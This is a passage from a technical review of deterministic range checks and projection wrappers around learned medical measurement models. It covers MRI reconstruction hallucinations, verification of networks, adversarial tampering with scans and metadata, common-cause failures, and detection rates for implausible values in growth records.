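For good methods, the repair barely reduces accuracy. Painchaud and colleagues conclude that it doesn't worsen the overall scores of inaccurate methods either, but their figures for Yang's method are mixed. The largest distance between its outlines and the experts' fell from 27.5 to 10.2 mm on average, probably because the repair removed stray regions far from the heart. However, its ejection fractions became much less accurate. As with the repaired volumes of 110 and 110 ml, the result is plausible but further from the value the doctor needs. Painchaud and colleagues acknowledge that a valid shape need not be close to the truth, and they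 show an example in which the repaired heart lies at a right angle to the real one.

The two remaining failures also come from a heart outlined sideways. The software rotates each shape to a standard position, repairs it, and rotates it back. Here the rotation was wrong, so the shape passed in the standard position but failed after the software rotated it back. A device should therefore check the final outline again and withhold it if it fails.

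Painchaud and colleagues argue that a plausible outline close to the expected one serves clinicians better than a system that occasionally produces absurd results. But clinicians can at least tell from an absurd outline that something went wrong. Withholding every invalid outline would be impractical, because the heart's volume depends on all the slices, and even Isensee's method produced an average of between two and three invalid slices per patient in the MRI test of 50 patients. A sensible compromise is to repair small flaws, such as a hole of a few pixels, and to withhold the measurement if the repair changes the area by more than a few percent.

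Later work has mostly tried to make invalid shapes rarer. *Preserving Cardiac Integrity* (2024) trains a network with a rule about which heart structures may touch, and reports considerably fewer violations but doesn't guarantee that none will occur. It notes that experts' outlines don't strictly follow the rule either, especially in MRI, so enforcing it strictly would reject some of the outlines used as references. *Relational Anatomical Supervision for Accurate 3D Multi-Chamber Cardiac Mesh Reconstruction* (2025) penalises overlap between heart chambers in three-dimensional models. *Anatomy-Aware 3D Mesh Refinement of Pericardium Segmentations on Computed Tomography* (2026) takes any network's outline of the sac around the heart and gradually pushes the surface away from structures it wrongly cuts through.

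*MedSAM2-Anatomy* (2026) segments muscles and bones, and skips a structure that is less than 15% as large as its partner on the other side of the body. If a scan cuts off one side, a model earlier in the pipeline may still return a sliver of the missing structure, and later steps can then mistake its partner for it. The slivers were at most 4.7% as large as their partners, while real pairs in whole-body scans were nearly equal in size, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

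### Agreement with the raw MRI signal

Some measurements come from images that a learned model helped create. An MRI scanner measures how strongly the slice of the body being imaged contains each of many wave patterns, from broad to fine, and a calculation called the Fourier transform turns these values into an image. To save time, the scanner can measure only some of the patterns, for example one in eight, and a neural network can fill in the rest.

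The software converts the network's image back into wave patterns, compares them with the scanner's data and replaces any that differ with the measured values. This data-consistency step is a projection, because it moves the image to the nearest one that agrees with the measurements.

The step can't correct errors that leave the measurements unchanged. Suppose an image has two pixels, the scanner measures only the sum of their brightnesses, which is 10, and the network returns 7 and 5. The step corrects them to 6 and 4, but the true values might be 9 and 1, with a bright spot in the first pixel. The step can't detect this error because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum at 10. The set of all changes that don't affect the measurements is called the null space.

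In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) use this to split a reconstruction error into two parts. One part conflicts with the measurements, so software can find and correct it without the true image. Finding the other part requires the true image, which no hospital has. They trained a network on 2,500 scans of adult brains and simulated a scan that measured a third of the data. In children's brains scanned on different machines, the network invented structures. In the regions with the most invented structure, its median similarity score was 0.84 for adults but 0.75 for children. Two methods that use no training images scored 0.73 and 0.76 on the children's scans, so the network lost its advantage over them.

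In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) tested whether something medically important can lie in the null space, the part of an image that the scan doesn't measure. They simulated a brain scan eight times faster than the original. They then took a detail from another patient, removed the part that the fast scan would have measured, and pasted the rest into the brain image. The fast scan therefore gave almost the same data with and without the detail. They gave each set of data to a U-Net, a standard network for reconstructing images from scan data.

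The two reconstructions looked alike, and neither contained the pasted detail, whether it was blood vessels or a cyst. When the researchers removed vessels instead, the network's reconstruction still showed them. If the altered image were the true one, the reconstruction would omit the patient's cyst or show vessels the patient doesn't have. A data-consistency step would not help, because the data fit both versions of the image.

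A mass from another scan behaved differently because much of it was visible in the measured data. Removing that part changed the mass's appearance, and no reconstruction consistent with the original data could contain the mass unaltered. The null space can therefore hide some findings but not others. The altered brain images are artificial, and the researchers judged by eye whether they looked realistic. They also modeled the scanner with a single receiving coil, whereas real scanners use several.

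The same construction gives a lower limit on the error. If two possible brains produce the same data, a method that returns one image must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the difference between them. Iagaru and colleagues tested this on 1,686 pairs that differed only in the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain. The larger of the U-Net's two errors was rarely as small as this limit, but was of the same order of magnitude. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) explains why better training cannot remove the problem. A network that accurately reconstructs two images with nearly the same data has to react strongly to tiny changes in the data, and for some inputs it will then wrongly add or omit a detail.

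*Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) describes networks that can change only the null space, the part of the image that the measurements do not determine. A fixed formula computes the measured part, so the result always agrees with the data to within the noise. But the same restriction means that the data cannot be used to check anything the network adds.

Some evidence of the problem comes from outside simulations. According to *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), the organisers of a reconstruction contest found that many of the best models invented features and some turned abnormal structures into seemingly normal ones. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction method. Image quality was at least as good as in standard scans in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artifacts.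 In two patients, the artifacts could have been mistaken for signs of disease, but other images showed no lesion. The quoted figures don't separate invented details from other effects of faster scanning.

The usual quality scores barely change when such errors occur. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate that erasing a small stroke of 100 mm³, about the size of a pea, changes a common score by only 0.03 decibels. They reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both such a score and a radiologist's assessment of the same images. That count is a minimum because it relies on what the studies reported. The review doesn't estimate how often lesions actually disappear.

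For a device that measures the size of a brain ventricle, agreement with the raw signal is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Iagaru and colleagues tried to automate a stronger check by searching more than 16,500 brain slices for two different images that could have produced the same data. Even the closest pairs differed too much for the search to identify ambiguous data. Their pasting method works, but a person has to choose which detail to paste. Before release, a developer could use it to paste larger and smaller ventricles into test scans. If the measured data barely change while the ventricle's width changes by several millimetres, the scan is too fast for that measurement, and the wrapper should withhold the measurement at that scan setting.

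## What can be proved about the released value

### The range guarantee

The basic guarantee is that for every input x, the device releases either a value in C(x) or no value. The proof follows from the wrapper's code, which returns the raw output y only after testing that y lies in C(x), and otherwise returns a different value from C(x) or a failure message. The proof doesn't depend on how the model arrived at y, so it holds even for an untrained network. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) makes the same point about a layer built into a network, whose guarantee applies to both convolutional networks and transformers.

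One of the guarantee's four conditions is that C(x) must contain at least one value. In the earlier case of a zoomed-in image at 40 weeks, it contains none, because the lower limit of 269 mm is above the upper limit of 220 mm. A wrapper that withholds then shows no number, which keeps the guarantee. A wrapper that clamps must return a value, and the common code `fmin(fmax(y, lo), hi)` returns 220 mm for every ordinary number y.

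The limits in the code must also be the ones the engineers intended. The proof applies to whatever limits the code contains, so after a coding error, such as a limit in the wrong unit, it is still valid but does not show that the released value is within the intended limits.

The check must run for every measurement. An export function that reads the model's output directly bypasses it. If the software hangs while measuring a second patient, the screen may still show 301 mm from the first, a value that passed the check for a different input x. The device can prevent this by clearing the screen before each measurement.

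Finally, the value must not change after the check. Rounding 350.7 mm to 351 mm can take a value just past its limit, which hardly matters, but averaging can do more harm. The bladder scanner may report only 0 ml or 20 to 1,000 ml, but averaging permitted readings of 0 and 30 ml gives 15 ml, which isn't permitted.

### When projection reduces the error

The range guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. A stronger result holds for wrappers that use projection. Let t be the true value and p the point of C nearest to y. If C is convex and contains t, then

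|p − t| ≤ |y − t|

In words, projection never increases the distance to the truth. (C must also include its own boundary, or there may be no nearest point.)

If y is a single number above the upper limit, moving it down to the limit brings it closer to the true value, because the true value is at or below the limit.

For several numbers, the proof looks at the triangle formed by y, p and t. Because C is convex, the straight line from p to t lies entirely inside it. If the angle at p were less than 90°, a short step from p towards t would lead to a permitted point even closer to y, and p would not be the nearest one. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and the longest side of the triangle is the one opposite, from y to t. This gives

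|y − t|² ≥ |y − p|² + |p − t|²

so the squared error falls by at least the square of the correction. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, use this argument for forecasts that have to fit known relations, such as regional sales that add up to a national total. *Rectified Factor Networks* (2015) relies on the same property of projection when it replaces negative numbers by 0.

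Einthoven's law is an example, since it holds in every patient and the readings that satisfy it form a flat, convex set. If a model returns the mismatched readings from earlier, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.4 mV for leads I, II and III, projection changes each by 0.1 mV, to 0.6, 1.1 and 0.5 mV. If the true values are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 mV, the combined error falls from 0.30 to 0.24 mV. But leads I and III were correct before and are now 0.1 mV too high. The theorem covers only the combined error, not the error in each value or in a number calculated from a model's outputs, such as an ejection fraction.

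The theorem also depends on how the wrapper measures distance. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, note that forecasters often rescale each variable by the size of its typical error. For the earlier head, with an estimated width of 100 mm and length of 94 mm, ordinary projection gives 97 mm for both. If the typical error is 1 mm for the width and 2 mm for the length, the rescaled projection moves the length more and gives 98.8 mm for both. If both are really 95 mm, the rescaled projection reduces the rescaled error from 5.0 to 4.2 but increases the ordinary error from 5.1 to 5.4 mm. Engineers therefore have to choose which kind of error to reduce.

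For a single measurement with limits a and b, there is also a simple bound on the error. If the released value and the true value both lie between a and b, they cannot differ by more than b − a. This holds whether the wrapper changed the value or passed it. At 33 weeks, the limits discussed earlier give these bounds:

| Limits | Permitted range | Largest possible error | Largest possible error for an average head |
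|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse cap | 0–472 mm | 472 mm | 302 mm |
| Growth standard, ±5 SD | 252–351 mm | 98 mm | 49 mm |
| Growth standard, ±3 SD | 272–331 mm | 59 mm | 30 mm |

A narrower interval gives a tighter guarantee. SonoBase, the ultrasound model with an average head-circumference error of 1.81 mm, usually has an error far smaller than any of these bounds. To guarantee an error of at most 10 mm, the interval could be only 10 mm wide. If it were centred on the average at 33 weeks, it would include the head circumferences of only about 39% of healthy fetuses.

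### When projection makes the error larger

Suppose the only permitted values are 0 and 10, the truth is 10 and the raw output is 4. The nearest permitted value is 0, so projection increases the error from 6 to 10. The set {0, 10} isn't convex because it leaves out the values in between. The bladder scanner has the same problem. If the bladder contains 25 ml and the model returns 8 ml, projection gives 0 ml, and a nurse will think the bladder is empty.

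Projection can also increase the error if the true value lies outside the limits. With an upper limit of 60, a true value of 65 and a raw output of 66, clamping raises the error from 1 to 5. The same would happen for the baby with hydrocephalus, whose head measured 460 mm, if a wrapper clamped values to the growth standard's limits.

Clamping can reduce the error even when the true value is outside the limits. An inequality in Nespoli and colleagues' paper gives the exact condition under which clamping doesn't increase the error: the true value must be at least as close to the clamped value as to the raw output. With an upper limit of 60 and a raw output of 66, this holds for true values up to the halfway point, 63. If the true value is 62, clamping reduces the error from 4 to 2.

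Curved relations between several values cause subtler failures. Girolimetto and colleagues study ratios such as mortality rates, which are deaths divided by population, and note that projecting onto a curved surface is not guaranteed in general to improve accuracy. In their tests, it still made forecasts of US mortality and Australian unemployment more accurate than the benchmarks. An ejection fraction is also a ratio, so a wrapper that adjusts it together with the two volumes until all three agree would need similar tests.

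Nespoli and colleagues prove that projection reduces the error if the surface of consistent values bends away from the raw output, but the outputs of good models tend to lie on the side it bends towards. Suppose a model estimates the side and the area of a square, and the image fits a side of 1 or 3 equally well. A network trained to minimise the squared error returns the averages, which are a side of 2 and an area of 5. The nearest consistent pair is about 2.22 and 4.95. Projection slightly increases the error in both cases, from 4.123 to 4.135 if the true pair is 1 and 1, and to 4.124 if it is 3 and 9.

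Unlike exact projection, approximate projection can increase the error even when C is convex and contains the true value. The layer in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* returns a permitted output after any preset number of steps, but not necessarily the nearest one. The increase in error is at most the distance between the layer's output and the exact projection.

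### Why fixed code is easier to verify than a network

A range check with fixed limits takes one number as its input. If that number is 32-bit, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, including NaN, and a computer that tests 100 million per second can test them all in about 43 seconds. If a model takes an image of 800 by 700 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has more than a million digits, so nobody can test the model on all of them.

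Exhaustive testing is impractical when the limits vary. With a 32-bit output and two 32-bit limits, the same computer would need about 25 trillion years to test every combination. But it is easy to prove that any number the code returns is within the limits, because the code returns y only if "y is at least lo" and "y is at most hi" are both true. If any of the three numbers is NaN, at least one comparison is false and the code returns no number.

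Comparing two stored numbers also involves no rounding, unlike most of the arithmetic in a network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* how rounding can break a mathematical proof. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid, should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.9374999 at about x = 15.000003. The researchers also checked 58 expected properties of standard functions, such as the logarithm and the square root, against all 32-bit inputs and found that only 42 held.

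In a test on 912 programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, eight automatic software verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs on average and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one network layer at a time, and they didn't fully support the standard mathematical functions. Engineers can avoid the last problem by keeping such functions out of the wrapper. Instead of calculating a logarithm for every scan, the device can store a lower and an upper limit for each of the 183 days from 14 to 40 weeks. The table can be checked separately, and the wrapper only has to look up two limits and compare the measurement with them.

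Specialised network verifiers do better, and many work with ranges of inputs. If part of a network computes 2a − 3b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, the smallest possible result is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1 and the largest is 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4. The verifier carries such ranges through the layers until it has a range for the output. A simple version of this method treats each occurrence of a quantity as if it could vary independently, so for a − a it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The verifier can get a tighter result by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

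*Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) reports that some properties of a collision-avoidance network with only five inputs once took more than 100 hours to verify. By contrast, an annual competition for verifiers in 2026 allowed six hours for 186 problems on this family of networks, or about two minutes each. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes network verification as an open problem.

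Most of the competition's image problems concern small changes to a particular picture. For a fetal scanner, a proof of this kind might show that no change of one grey level per pixel can move the result for one stored image by more than 5 mm. It would not cover the next patient's image. Engineers want to prove that the model measures every image of a fetal head correctly, but they can't state that property formally because nobody has a mathematical definition of "an image of a fetal head".

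The competition also includes networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some specifications require the estimate to stay within a set range whenever the sensor readings lie within given ranges. An outside wrapper keeps the estimate within the set range for all readings, without anyone having to analyze the network. Verifying the network instead shows whether the wrapper will ever have to intervene for the readings in the specification.

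A device can combine the two approaches by having fixed code check the conditions of a proof about the network. If the proof covers only certain inputs, the code rejects any others. Xiang describes another combination for control systems. Two extra networks, built from the original network's weights, calculate lower and upper bounds on the system's state while it runs.

### Vancomycert

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof about a network with a proof about a patient. Its case study concerns drug dosing rather than measurement. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and may fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Every 12 hours, a small network sets the dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification requires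 that the concentration never exceed a limit, C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

Network verifiers can't handle an unlimited series of doses, so Sirman and colleagues looked for a property of a single dose that would be enough. It is

c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe

Here c is the concentration when the network chooses the dose, f(c) is that dose, and K is the most that one unit of the drug can raise the concentration. For example, if the limit is 20 mg/l, the concentration is 12 mg/l and each milligram adds at most 0.01 mg/l, the dose can be at most 800 mg.

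Marabou, a network verifier, checks the property for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C and a white cell count within a set range. For concentrations above 99% of the limit, it checks instead that the network outputs a dose below a tiny threshold, which counts as zero in the proof.

A proof checked with the program Rocq then shows that this property is enough to keep the total drug level within the limit for any number of doses, provided each dose reaches its peak before the patient takes the next. When the patient takes a new dose, the drug left over from earlier ones is therefore already declining, and the new dose adds at most K·f(c). The total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

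The Rocq proof works for any function with the required property, so a wrapper could guarantee that property by capping each dose at (C_safe − c)/K. The theorem would then hold even with an unverified network, and verifying the network would show that the cap never lowers a dose.

Either way, the result depends on assumptions about the patient. The model treats the body as a single container, although more accurate models of vancomycin use several. It also assumes the drug is taken by mouth, but doctors usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof assumes values for the rates of absorption and elimination and for the volume through which the drug spreads. If that volume is 20% smaller than assumed, the 800 mg dose raises the concentration by 10 mg/l instead of 8, and the total reaches 22 mg/l. The total also reaches 22 mg/l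 if the blood test shows 12 mg/l when the true concentration is 14.

Another gap is that the formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the network has chosen. It leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood at the start of treatment, although the theorem allows a starting concentration above zero.

Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. They trained the network on 50 simulated patients, using the same kind of drug model as in the proof, and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A controller that never gave vancomycin would also satisfy the theorem.

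### Tampering with the input

The range guarantee also covers inputs that someone has altered on purpose. If an attacker changes the pixels of a scan at 33 weeks but not the recorded age, the ±5 SD limits still block any value below 252 mm or above 351 mm. But the wrapper doesn't stop the attacker from moving the result anywhere within that range. If the wrapper releases a value of 265 mm for an average head of 301 mm, that value is 3.7 SD below the average, which meets Haddad and colleagues' definition of microcephaly.

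Researchers have made such changes to several kinds of medical data. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) describes changes to recordings of brain activity that raised models' average estimate by at least a chosen amount, while random noise hardly affected it. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), larger changes moved a network's estimate of an object's position in a CT scan further from the true position, although large changes also visibly damaged the image. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that input changes too small to see create false details in the reconstructed scan, so a model that measured from this scan would start with a false image.

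An attacker may not need to alter individual pixels. In *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification* (2020), changing how an ultrasound machine turns echoes into an image led to a wrong diagnosis in 13 of 27 cases that the model had classified correctly. The paper suggests studying image scaling next, and scaling is an obvious target in a measuring device. An attacker who raises the recorded number of millimetres per pixel by 10% changes a head measurement from 301 mm to 331 mm without attacking the model, and the ±5 SD limits allow the result.

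Altered metadata can also change the limits. If the attacker changes the input from x to x′, the released value lies in C(x′), which may differ greatly from C(x). With limits at ±5 SD, changing the recorded age from 33 to 40 weeks raises the upper limit from 351 to 399 mm. An attacker who can choose any age from 14 to 40 weeks can bring any value between 70 and 399 mm within the growth limits.

A fixed outer range that doesn't depend on the file still limits the effect of a tampered file on the released value. A digital signature on the image and its metadata can reveal changes made after the scanner signed them, but not before. The device should also protect the stored limits, since an attacker who can edit them doesn't need to alter the scan.

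### Failures common to the model and the wrapper

Suppose a model makes a gross error in one scan in 1,000, and the wrapper misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two failures are independent, the device releases a gross error once in a million scans. But if a single fault makes both the model and the wrapper fail in one scan in 10,000, the rate is at least 100 times higher. Engineers can therefore justify multiplying the two failure rates only if they have looked for common causes.

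One such cause is a calibration error in the scanner. If all lengths come out 3% too large, a perimeter limit calculated from the view grows with them, as it does with a wrong pixel scale. The growth standard's limits don't move, but they are too wide to catch such a small error. At 33 weeks, a head of 277 mm is 2.5 SD below the average, low enough that ISUOG recommends referral. On the miscalibrated scanner it measures 285 mm, or 1.7 SD below, and the fetus may not get the referral.

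Limits taken from the manufacturer's own data can contain the same error as the model. If the manufacturer trains the model and sets the limits using measurements from scanners that read 3% too large, the model learns the inflated values and the limits shift to match. Tests on more images from those scanners won't reveal the error. Running the wrapper on a separate processor helps if the first processor crashes, but not if both use the same wrong scale.

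To find a calibration error, someone has to compare the device with an independent reference. For an ultrasound scanner, the reference can be a phantom, a test object of known size. If the phantom's circumference is 300 mm and the device reports 309 mm, the scale is probably 3% too large, even though both numbers are well within the limits.

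## Errors that stay inside the limits

A wrapper stops only impossible or very unusual values, so it releases any wrong measurement that looks ordinary. Suppose a fetus at 33 weeks has a head circumference of 300 mm. The table lists faults that could change this reading and the kinds of limit that would catch the result. The physical limit is the ellipse cap of 472 mm. The physiological limits come from the growth standard and are 252 to 351 mm at ±5 SD and 272 to 331 mm at ±3 SD.

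| Fault | Reading | Limits that catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit error, ten times too large | 3,000 mm | Physical and physiological |
| Unit error, ten times too small | 30 mm | Physiological only |
| Pixel scale 10% too large | 330 mm | None |
| Outline 2 mm inside the outer edge of the skull | 287 mm | None |
| Abdomen outlined instead of the head | 284 mm | None |
| Image of another fetus at 33 weeks | 312 mm | None |
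| Image of another fetus at 20 weeks | 172 mm | Physiological only |

The 330 mm reading falls within even the narrower limits, though only by about 1 mm. Comparing the scale in the file with the scanner's depth setting would reveal the fault, but that checks the input rather than the measurement.

If the model measures the abdomen instead of the head, the wrapper can easily miss the error because the abdomen is nearly as big. The INTERGROWTH-21st equations give an average abdominal circumference of about 284 mm at 33 weeks, so the mistake looks like a slightly small head. An image of another healthy fetus of the same age is even harder to catch, since about 997 in 1,000 such heads lie within ±3 SD. The 20-week image fails the check only if the wrapper still has the right patient's gestational age. If the age comes from the same wrong record as the image, the ±3 SD limits move to 150–195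 mm and the 172 mm reading passes.

### The detection rate

A wrapper's detection rate is the share of wrong values that fall outside the allowed set:

detection rate = number of wrong values outside C(x) / number of all wrong values

The definition of detection rate requires a tolerance, because every measurement is slightly off. A developer might count a head circumference as wrong if it differs from the true value by more than 10 mm. The rate also depends on which errors the model makes. A wrapper that catches only tenfold unit errors has a detection rate near 100% if almost all the errors are of that kind, and near zero if the model's usual error is to outline the abdomen instead of the head.

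The normal curve gives the rate at which the limits catch an error of a given size. At 33 weeks, head size in healthy fetuses has an SD of 9.8 mm, so a 20 mm overestimate raises a reading by about 2 SD. The +3 SD limit catches that error only if the head was already at least about 1 SD above average. The table gives the results for healthy fetuses, assuming that error size doesn't depend on head size.

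| Size of the error | Caught at ±3 SD | Caught at ±5 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 20 mm | 17% | 0.2% |
| 30 mm | 52% | 3% |
| 50 mm | 98% | 54% |
| 100 mm | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A 20 mm error can move the measurement of an average head to the level at which ISUOG recommends referral. If the model makes such an error in 100 of 10,000 scans, a wrapper with limits at ±3 SD stops 17 of the wrong values and about 27 correct ones, and releases the other 83 wrong values. Wrong values still make up 0.83% of those released, compared with 1% without a wrapper.

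The wrapper does better against a fault that affects every patient. At 33 weeks, a scale error of 10% puts the measured head circumference past the +3 SD limit if the true value is above 301 mm, as it is for about half of healthy fetuses. The wrapper would therefore refuse about half of the measurements at that age, instead of the usual 27 in 10,000. The other patients would still get a wrong measurement, but a hospital that monitors the refusal rate would discover the fault after a few scans. With limits at ±5 SD, the wrapper would refuse only about 4% of these measurements, and the hospital would take longer to discover the fault.

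### Detection rates in children's growth records

Errors in children's heights, weights and head sizes can also stay inside the limits, which is a problem for doctors and researchers. If someone enters a weight of 30 pounds as 30 kg, a drug dose calculated from it will be 2.2 times the correct dose. A limit that is the same for all ages won't catch this mistake, because 30 kg is a normal weight for a nine-year-old.

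Researchers can measure a check's detection rate by planting errors in real records and counting how many it finds. Shi, Korsiak and Roth (*New approach for the identification of implausible values and outliers*, 2018) altered 5% of 8,888 head measurements from infants in Bangladesh. Woolley, Handel and colleagues (*Is it time to stop sweeping data cleaning under the carpet?*, 2020) planted errors in 1% of the weight records of 42,803 people in Britain. Massara, Asrar and colleagues (*New approaches and technical considerations in detecting outlier measurements and trajectories*, 2023) planted errors ranging from 0.5 to 5 SD in records of healthy Canadian infants and severely malnourished Kenyan children. All three studies compared fixed limits with checks that use context, such as a child's other measurements.

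| Study | Check | Errors caught | Correct values flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | World Health Organization (WHO) limits, ±5 SD | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | The child's own growth line | 10.7% | 2.4% |
| Woolley and colleagues | Fixed limits | 56.4% | 0.04% |
| Woolley and colleagues | Model of each person's growth | 86.0% | 0.25% |
| Massara and colleagues | WHO limits | 0.2–99.6% | 0.1–1.2% |
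| Massara and colleagues | Average of children who grow similarly | 5.7–99.1% | 0.1–4.8% |

The results for fixed limits range from almost useless to almost perfect because the researchers planted different kinds of errors. About two thirds of the errors in the Bangladeshi data were smaller than 1 SD, so they could rarely push a child's measurement past 5 SD. In the British data, half of the errors were random numbers up to 500 kg, and the rest were slips such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit. An upper limit of 250 kg is bound to catch many of these errors.

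The 99.6% figure also needs caution because Massara and colleagues created these errors by adding 5 SD to a measurement's distance from the average, which puts almost any value past a 5 SD limit. None of their methods for checking single measurements found even half of the errors under 2 SD.

Context improved detection in all three studies, but it also produced more false rejections. To check a head measurement, Shi and colleagues fit a straight line through the child's SD scores at different ages. They then divide the measurement's distance from the line by the typical scatter around it, and flag ratios beyond ±5. They estimate the scatter without that measurement, because a large error would inflate the estimate and be harder to detect. Applied to all the Bangladeshi head measurements, this check would catch about 48 of 444 planted errors and flag about 203 other values. The WHO limits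 would catch about two planted errors and flag 17 other values. Some of these other values may be real errors, because the researchers did not clean the data first.

Woolley and colleagues' model has a better ratio. Per 10,000 records, of which 100 contain a planted error, it catches 86 errors and flags 25 correct values, while fixed limits catch 56 errors and flag four correct values. But the model's calculation failed to reach a solution in about 24% of their simulations, mostly those with unrealistically many errors. A device that relied on such a model would need a rule for handling those failures.

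They also tested limits a developer might be tempted to use, set at 3 SD from the average of the data itself. These caught only 6% of the errors. A few enormous values had raised the SD of the weights from 30 to 1,136 kg, so the upper limit was almost 3.5 tonnes. A developer who derives limits from a device's past output has to remove the gross errors first.

A fetal scanner often has too little history for the better checks. Shi and colleagues' method needs at least four measurements of a child, and it uses later ones to judge earlier ones, which a device can't do during the scan. They also tested a method that, like a delta check, uses only the previous measurement. It caught 0.2% of the errors in head measurements and flagged nearly 14% of the correct values. Still, a patient's history can reveal errors that no range check can. In *Child stunting starts in utero*, a study of Ugandan infants,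 every recorded length was plausible for its visit, but some were implausible given the same child's other lengths.

A method's error detection rate in one set of records is a poor guide to its rate in another. *Automated identification of implausible values in growth data* (2017) reports that its method had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 90%, measured against physicians' judgment. *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data* explains that the method compares each value with a weighted average of the child's other values. Woolley and colleagues cite a later comparison of this method with two others, in which all three caught fewer than 19% of errors and this one did worst.

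Some evidence favours plain fixed limits. In *Identifying biologically implausible values in big longitudinal data*, de Mello e Silva, de Jesus Silva and colleagues (2024) examined 50 million records of Brazilian children under five, including one with a height of almost 10 km. WHO limits flagged about 5% of the heights and weights, and a check of each child's growth then flagged at most another 1.5%. Nobody knows which values were wrong, so the study cannot give a detection rate, but it suggests that when people type in numbers by hand, fixed limits catch most of the errors that these checks can find. Whether the same is true of a learned model depends on how often its errors are gross, which a developer can find out only by testing the model.

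A check that uses context can also miss values that a simple limit would stop. In *Cleaning of anthropometric data from PCORnet electronic health records using automated algorithms* (2022), the algorithm that flagged the most measurements in children still left in some more extreme ones. A device should keep its fixed limits even if it adds a check that uses context.

False rejections again fall on patients with extreme but real measurements. *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts* describes three patients with such heights, whom the automated cleaning removed and the researchers put back after review. Two had Marfan syndrome, which often makes people very tall, and one had Prader-Willi syndrome, which often makes them short.

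### Falsely low glucose readings

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could report falsely low glucose levels. People with diabetes wear these sensors on the skin and use the readings to decide on food and insulin. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by January 7, 2026, though this doesn't establish that the readings caused each of them. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

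The fault was in the sensors, not in a learned model. Abbott (2025) traced it to a single production line, one of several, that had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. The same problem would arise with a wrapper around a learned model if a faulty sensor supplied its input.

Suppose a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the sensor reports 120. The reading is in a healthy range, so the person may skip insulin they need. If the true level is 110 and the sensor reports 60, the person may eat sugar without needing it. Both readings are possible glucose levels, so a range check passes them. Raising the lower limit to 70 mg/dL would block the false reading of 60, but it would also hide every real episode of low glucose, which is one of the main things the device is meant to detect.

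A check on sudden changes would probably not help much either. The FDA's notice describes readings that are too low over an extended period, and a sensor that always reads 50 mg/dL too low produces a smooth curve. The notice advises patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. The meter provides an independent measurement, but only after the patient suspects a problem.

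Abbott's remedy uses the sensor's serial number rather than its readings. Patients enter the number on a website, which shows whether the sensor may be faulty. A device could run this lookup automatically when someone starts a new sensor. This simple deterministic check could stop plausible but wrong values, though only after the manufacturer had found the fault.

### Missed low oxygen

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen saturation from how much of each passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can make the estimate too high. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with laboratory measurements of arterial blood taken within ten minutes, and counted how often the oximeter showed 92% to 96% when the true saturation was below 88%, which is dangerously low.

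At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 88 of 749 measurements in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in White patients (3.6%). In a second group, from many hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. Valbuena and colleagues (2022) found a smaller gap in hospitals for US veterans, with rates of 19.6% for Black patients and 15.6% for White patients. Their definition included all oximeter readings of 92% or more. The rates vary with the patients and the definition, but they were higher for Black patients in all three comparisons.

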